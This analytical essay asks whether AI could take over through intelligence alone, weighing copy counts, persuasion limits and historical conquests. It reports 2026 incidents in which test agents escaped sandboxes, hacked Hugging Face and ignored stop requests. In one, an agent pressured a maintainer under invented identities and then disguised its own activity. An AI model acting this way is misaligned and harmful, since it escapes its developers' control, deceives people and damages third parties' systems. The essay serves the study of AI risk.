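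Differences between people are also a poor guide to machines because they are so small. In the persuasion experiments, people within the same group typically differed by less than a point in how far they moved opinions, while the AI was more than four points ahead of the best group. IQ can't measure intelligence far beyond the human range, since it only ranks people against each other. An IQ of 160 means roughly the top one in 30,000, and an IQ of 200 would be the top one in 76 billion, more than nine times the number of people alive. Ball asks us to imagine a child with an IQ of 1,000, which is far above any score that ranking people could produce.

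Small differences between people can still have large effects. According to the Hindustan Times, research from 2015 found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters' advantage comes partly from practice and hard work, not just from being cleverer, but the result shows that human forecasting skill hadn't levelled off at the level of ordinary forecasters.

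### Whether any of the curves has flattened

As of 2025, AI persuasiveness was still rising with scale, but slowly. If each tenfold increase in computing keeps adding 1.6 points, doubling a 10-point effect would take about two million times as much. Better post-training might get there sooner. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations they had tried would move people by 15.9 points on average. The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved people by about 14. The two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups, so we can't conclude that progress has stopped, but the results show no sudden large gain.

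If persuasion depends on the volume of facts, it may be limited by how fast people read, which a more intelligent AI can't change. In a typical conversation, which lasted 14 minutes, an unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words. Reading them would take eight minutes at 240 words a minute. The AI made about 37 checkable claims, three times as many as the slowed-down version, and this made it about four points more persuasive. Tripling the number of claims again would give people about 24 minutes of reading.

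Defenders of the any-channel argument can answer that a much smarter system would find some better method than volume, and experiments on today's models can't rule that out. But in those experiments, some sophisticated human techniques worked less well than simply telling a model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's experiences.

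Forecasting looks closer to a ceiling. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where the price of a bet shows how likely traders think an event is, and it gives entrants that price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entrants in August. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number of entrants. So when AI systems match superforecasters on these questions, both may be stuck at about the same level as the market.

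In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy is already near its limit. He expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting, and far better at most other things. In a study he co-wrote, prediction markets forecast sports results and film revenues only slightly more accurately than very simple statistical models did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will become much better than people at forecasting. He points out that sports leagues try to make their results hard to predict, while governments mostly don't.

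Even Alexander's optimistic estimates are modest. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give. From rough comparisons with past improvements, he gets answers between 54% and 62%. He is understandably excited, since that improvement would be worth a fortune to a trader. But an AI that accurate would still often be surprised, and would need to recover from surprises rather than plan for them in advance.

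Chess shows the least flattening. When the Jerusalem players faced Leela, the network it uses for rook odds hadn't improved in a year, but improvements to its move search were still making it stronger. Leela's developers expect odds chess to keep improving faster than ordinary chess. There must be a ceiling, because a person who made no mistakes would always win from a rook up. How high it is depends on how often people blunder, and they blunder much less when they have time to think.

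## The reply that a modest edge over people is enough

Many defenders of the any-channel argument answer the near-omnipotence objection by saying an AI could be dangerous if it were only somewhat better than people, or about as good and far more numerous. They argue that it doesn't need to reach the ceiling on any skill if the people it faces are far below that ceiling.

A reply to Ball posted online in 2026 objects that he makes omnipotence the requirement for an AI takeover, which nobody else had done, and then shows that no AI would meet it. The reply accepts that Ball may be right that an AI couldn't infer relativity from a falling apple, but argues that nobody needs relativity to make a biological weapon. It compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should think about what it could do to them in a year. The grown tiger stands for a world with a billion robots, in which AI does almost every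 job and runs the armed forces, the media and the laboratories, perhaps with some human oversight. According to the reply, an AI in that position could kill us without being a superintelligence.

This is a good answer to much of Ball's essay. Ball expects AI to become so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people will struggle to imagine turning it off. Such an AI would already have much of the capital and private knowledge that he counts as obstacles to a takeover. But he asked what an AI could do with its intelligence alone, and the AI in this story has a billion robots because people built them and gave it control of them.

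One reader added that species have often driven others to extinction without being much more intelligent. Rats have done this to many island birds, but they did it by breeding quickly and eating eggs. If anything, the example suggests that a dangerous AI might not need much intelligence. It isn't evidence of how much an AI could do with intelligence and little else.

### Numbers in place of brilliance

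Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is the best-known case for danger without superintelligence. Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, asks whether AI systems would win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they might. The systems he imagines are no cleverer than people, and each can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but there are a great many of them.

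He gets the number from the difference between what it costs to train a model and what it costs to run one. Using figures adapted from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power that trained the model could run this many copies for a year:

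10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

That is roughly 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

The number of copies that could run at the same time depends on how long the training took. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of estimates like this one, gives 100 days as a common length for the largest training runs. A developer who did all that arithmetic in 100 days must own enough chips to run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

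The survey's other estimates include one from Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts what a leading company could run by the end of 2027. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2025, covers existing hardware instead.

| Who made the estimate | Number of copies | What they are copies of |
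|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 300,000 | GPT-4, each producing ten tokens (pieces of words) a second |
| AI 2027 | 1 million, thinking 50 times as fast as people | A superintelligence, using 6% of one company's computing power |
| Epoch AI | 7 million, but anywhere from 400,000 to 300 million | Workers who can do only what AI could already do in 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps 100 million | The first AGI, counted as human equivalents |
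| Karnofsky | 300 million | The first human-level AI |

Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as one worker. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals about 80 million people if a working day is measured by the number of tokens a person could think in eight hours. The estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million if a day is measured by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed to do eight hours of human programming work. All of these figures are larger than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's biggest employer.

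### Ricón's assessment

The blogger José Luis Ricón thinks Karnofsky is essentially right but calls his figure of several hundred million copies misleading. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (Ricón, 2022), he points out that running copies takes memory as well as arithmetic. The 1,024 graphics processors he assumes were used to train GPT-3 could do enough arithmetic for about 85,000 copies to each produce a token every second. (Ricón says 125,000, apparently because he divided by the wrong number.) But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and each processor holds 32 gigabytes, so fewer than 100 copies fit into memory at once. Even if future improvements multiplied this by 100, he says, it would be nowhere near Karnofsky's figure.

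Ricón is right that memory lowers the number, but it doesn't have to lower it a thousandfold, because one copy in memory can do the work of many people. A server can load a model once and use it for many conversations at the same time, each of which needs only some extra memory. AI companies serve their customers this way. If every loaded copy of GPT-3 handled 100 conversations, the processors could run more than 9,000 conversations at once, about a ninth of what the arithmetic alone would allow.

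Ricón doesn't think the number matters much. He would consider speed, memory and planning instead. He imagines a version of Google whose employees share thoughts instantly, remember everything and think 100 times faster than normal, and he believes it could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". He reaches this conclusion after ruling out the abilities that sceptics find hardest to believe. His AI has no advanced nanotechnology, can't make itself much smarter, and manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist.

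He is much less worried about what such a system could do from a poor starting position. He says that an AI in a data centre sent back in time to the Amazon jungle couldn't do anything of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London might not do much better. He considers systems that only answer questions a lesser problem. He also offers $1,000 to anyone who can convince him that an AI could talk arbitrary people into letting it out of confinement, even if they knew what it was and had heard the arguments about AI risk. So he accepts the modest-edge reply but doubts the any-channel argument, and the two positions are consistent.

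### Speed, coordination and small gains

Speed gives an AI more time to prepare. If a reader takes a day to answer a message, an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can do the equivalent of 50 days of human planning for its next message while it waits. It can't use its speed to make the reader answer sooner.

Coordination may be a bigger advantage. Ricón says that companies waste effort because employees can't share thoughts directly, have to attend meetings, and sometimes quit or expose wrongdoing. Copies of one model would all start with the same knowledge, and if one was willing to join a plot, the others might be too. But they would also share blind spots. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of missing a trap, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten billion. For ten identical copies that see the same evidence, that chance could be close to 10%.

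Small gains can also build up. A slightly higher chance of success at each step, for example, can make a 20-step plan much more likely to succeed. Gains in wealth build up too, but slowly if the edge is small. Suppose a group of AIs controls 1% of the world's resources and everyone else's holdings grow by 3% a year. If the AIs' holdings grow by 30% a year, they catch up with everyone else in about 20 years. At 4% a year, they need about 475 years. The starting amount also matters. Even at 30%, AIs that began with a billionth of the world's resources would need 89 years, and AIs that began with nothing could not catch up through growth alone.

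### Rivals with the same edge

An AI with an edge over people may still have to defeat other AIs. One sceptic argues that an AI's chance of taking control depends mostly on how its abilities compare with those of other agents, including other AIs, and hardly at all on its absolute abilities. He expects AIs to specialise as people do, so no single system will be the best at everything. He worries about a sudden concentration of ability in one group, but thinks it very unlikely. He puts the risk of human extinction from any cause at about one in a million per year over the next ten years.

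He is right that rivals matter, but his figure requires great confidence that no group will get far ahead and that the rivals will oppose it. Karnofsky doubts that they will. He says a balance of power among AIs won't protect people if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together against us. The outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of people.

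The disagreement is therefore largely about who would side with whom. If five companies run equal numbers of equally good AIs and one company's AIs rebel, the rebels face four times their own number. A simple model of battle, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, suggests how much skill they would need to make up for this. When everyone on each side can shoot at everyone on the other, a side's strength is:

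strength = (skill of each fighter) × (number of fighters)²

A side outnumbered four to one needs fighters 16 times as effective. Fighters who are 50% better can overcome a side that outnumbers them by up to about 22%, because 1.22² is about 1.5. This arithmetic doesn't apply literally to hacking or politics, but it shows why people who rely on a modest edge talk so much about how many are on each side. If the other four companies' AIs joined the rebels instead, the edge would hardly matter.

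Copies of one model probably have more in common than models from different companies do. We don't know whether models trained separately, but in similar ways and on much the same text, would treat each other as allies.

### Conquests by small forces

Defenders often cite two Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had brought down the Aztec Empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Defenders argue that if a few hundred people with a modest advantage could defeat an empire of millions, something with a larger advantage could defeat all of us.

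The Spaniards had steel weapons, guns and horses, but tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs also fought beside Cortés. Smallpox killed much of the Aztec capital's population before he besieged it, and Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war. The alliances are the part of the analogy defenders can best use, since an AI could also look for allies among people with grievances. But an AI limited to text could offer them only advice and promises, not soldiers as Cortés did.

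In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but he recovered because the Tlaxcalans took him in. An AI whose attempt failed might have no such refuge if its developers could stop running it.

We also hear less about the small forces that lost. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, expecting to conquer it. Only four people from the expedition survived to reach Mexico. Famous conquests show that small forces can win, but we would need to count the failures too to estimate how often they do.

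The British East India Company may be a better comparison. It traded in India for about a century and a half before it ruled large parts of the country. Indian rulers let it trade because they profited from it. It hired mostly Indian soldiers, and in 1765, after his side had lost a battle to the Company, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The Company's edge was fairly modest at first, and it turned that edge into power by using access that others had given it for their own reasons.

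### How the reply changes the claim

Karnofsky expects something similar with AI. He thinks people will create huge numbers of AIs and put them in charge of company decisions, robots and weapons because doing so is profitable. The AIs could behave well until they were strong enough to win.

This is a serious argument for the danger of AI, but it isn't the any-channel argument. Copies, computing power and control of infrastructure are affordances. A model doesn't become 300 million workers by being clever. It becomes 300 million workers when somebody runs it on enough chips. The two arguments apply to different combinations of skill and access:

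| | Narrow channel | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Modest edge over people | Neither argument covers this case | Enough for power, according to the modest-edge reply |
| Enormous edge over people | Enough for power, according to the any-channel argument | Enough for power if either argument is right |

Both claims could be true, because an AI needs less skill when it has more access, but neither implies the other. Proving that a human-level AI with an army could defeat us would not show that a superintelligence with only a text window could. Ball could be right that intelligence alone would not get an AI very far, and people could still lose control to an AI of ordinary intelligence if they gave it everything it needed.

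The arguments also lead to different advice. If the any-channel argument is right, restricting a capable enough AI's access won't help much. But if the danger comes from a modest edge combined with wide access, restricting access removes much of the danger. A defender who answers Ball with the modest-edge reply therefore can't claim on the same grounds that confinement is useless.

Ricón says the odds of an AI beating humanity aren't fixed, and he would put more effort into making the world harder to take over, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in software. He suspects this may be easier than making sure an AI has the right goals.

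### A modest edge through a narrow channel

The reply that a modest edge is enough would still support the any-channel argument if it held for an AI that starts with very little (the top left corner of the table). But most substitutes for brilliance work badly for such an AI.

Numbers are the clearest case. Suppose all 300 million copies share one outlet, a screen that one person reads. A single copy writing ten words a second is already more than twice as fast as most people can read, so the other copies can't increase how much the person reads. They could each write a draft and send only the best. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 300 million about 5.9. That is a real gain, but it takes 300,000 times as many copies, and they would need to know which draft would work on this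 reader.

If each copy of the AI has its own reader, the number of copies matters a great deal. More copies give the AI more channels without making it more persuasive, and it needs to find only the few people who would agree to do it an improper favour.

Defenders sometimes cite Hitler as someone who took over a country by talking. Ricón replies that Hitler's success was far from certain and depended on German anger about the country's position after the First World War. He thinks no amount of persuasive skill would have convinced Germans that paperclips were the only thing worth making. His argument doesn't rule out a plan in which a speaker gains power with a popular cause and then switches to a different one. Hitler's party also had its own paramilitary force, so he didn't rely on talking alone.

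Karnofsky comes closest to a narrow channel when he considers a world where people have deliberately kept human-level AIs few in number. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because there would be a lot of computing power to rent and few other AIs competing for it. A single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and recruit a few people to help. It could then earn money and rent more computers until it had a huge population of copies.

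If each copy earns enough in a month to pay for two copies the next month, one copy becomes 268 million in 28 months. But this growth lasts only while a copy earns more than it costs to run. If anyone can legally rent an equally good AI, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, leaving the runaway copies little money to pay for more copies. That suggests the plan would work best for an AI with few rivals, as Karnofsky says, and that it depends more on the AI's edge over other AIs than on its edge over people.

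The AI would also have to get its computers from somebody. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI. Owners outside the leading laboratories have plenty of it, but they could refuse to rent it to customers they can't identify. Ricón adds that large models need more memory than ordinary computers have, so an AI could copy itself only to large data centres, which tend to be well defended. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher who reviewed Ricón's essay, answered that an AI could spread itself over many smaller machines more easily than Ricón thinks, and could take over part of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing.

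Even in this version, the AI starts with an internet connection and servers it can break into. An AI that can only send text to one reader would first have to gain that access. A modest edge over people, which skilled con artists already have, doesn't seem to be enough for that if the reader is careful.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Two incidents from the same month show what existing systems can do when they start with more than that. In both, the agents were trying to pass tests of their hacking ability, not attempting a takeover.

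In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal research model, which had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, did most of this. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of the runs.

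| | OpenAI's agents | Agents in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | Isolated virtual computers without internet access, and an internal service for installing software | The open internet, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off |
| What they gained | Contact with each other, internet access, and control of parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Accounts under false names and some limited effects outside the test |
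| What stopped them | A security alert, after which OpenAI began to end the runs | A person who refused their code, and later a security alert, after which AISI ended the runs within an hour |

OpenAI's agents are the better evidence for the any-channel argument, because they started with a little access and repeatedly used what they had to gain more, until they had a lot. They also made up for their individual limits by pooling their work and computing power, which OpenAI says let them do far more than any one of them could have done alone. When the company rebuilt the service the agents had been using to exchange messages, they found another way to exchange them the same day.

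But they didn't coordinate especially well. Some got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. Many had already found the answers they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days without raising their scores, because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found the answers.

People's mistakes also helped the AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and didn't act on them. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how significant those messages were. A smarter AI might not need people to make such mistakes, but for almost two months nobody who understood the problem was trying to stop this one.

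The agents were still a long way from lasting power. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says they gained enough control to change Hugging Face's private source code, and such changes could have done great damage. Hugging Face then closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys. It found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests.

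They may have been able to do more than this. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to a test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An AI that wanted to survive would presumably have tried harder to hide and to find other computers to run on.

Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the incident involved a system of tools, permissions and network connections, not just a model. There were many agents because OpenAI was running many tests at once, and some used an enormous amount of computing power. A text-only adviser would have none of this.

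The AISI case is more informative about persuasion. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 troublesome actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs weren't independent. Some agents left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project that anyone can use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused any real harm.

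The maintainer's ordinary habit of checking code before accepting it was a sufficient safeguard. But we can't infer much from one refusal about how often such pressure would succeed. Even if half of all maintainers would have given in, we would still have seen a refusal half the time. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. If the maintainer had agreed, the agent would have gained a chance to reach other people's computers, but it would still have needed to keep that access once somebody noticed.

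AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. OpenAI's agents are more troubling because they found a way onto the internet when OpenAI believed it had kept them off it. Defenders of the claim can therefore argue that a modest edge may be enough to discover that a channel is wider than developers think, even if it isn't enough to gain power through a channel that really is narrow. The protection that limited access provides would then depend on how well developers know what access they have given.
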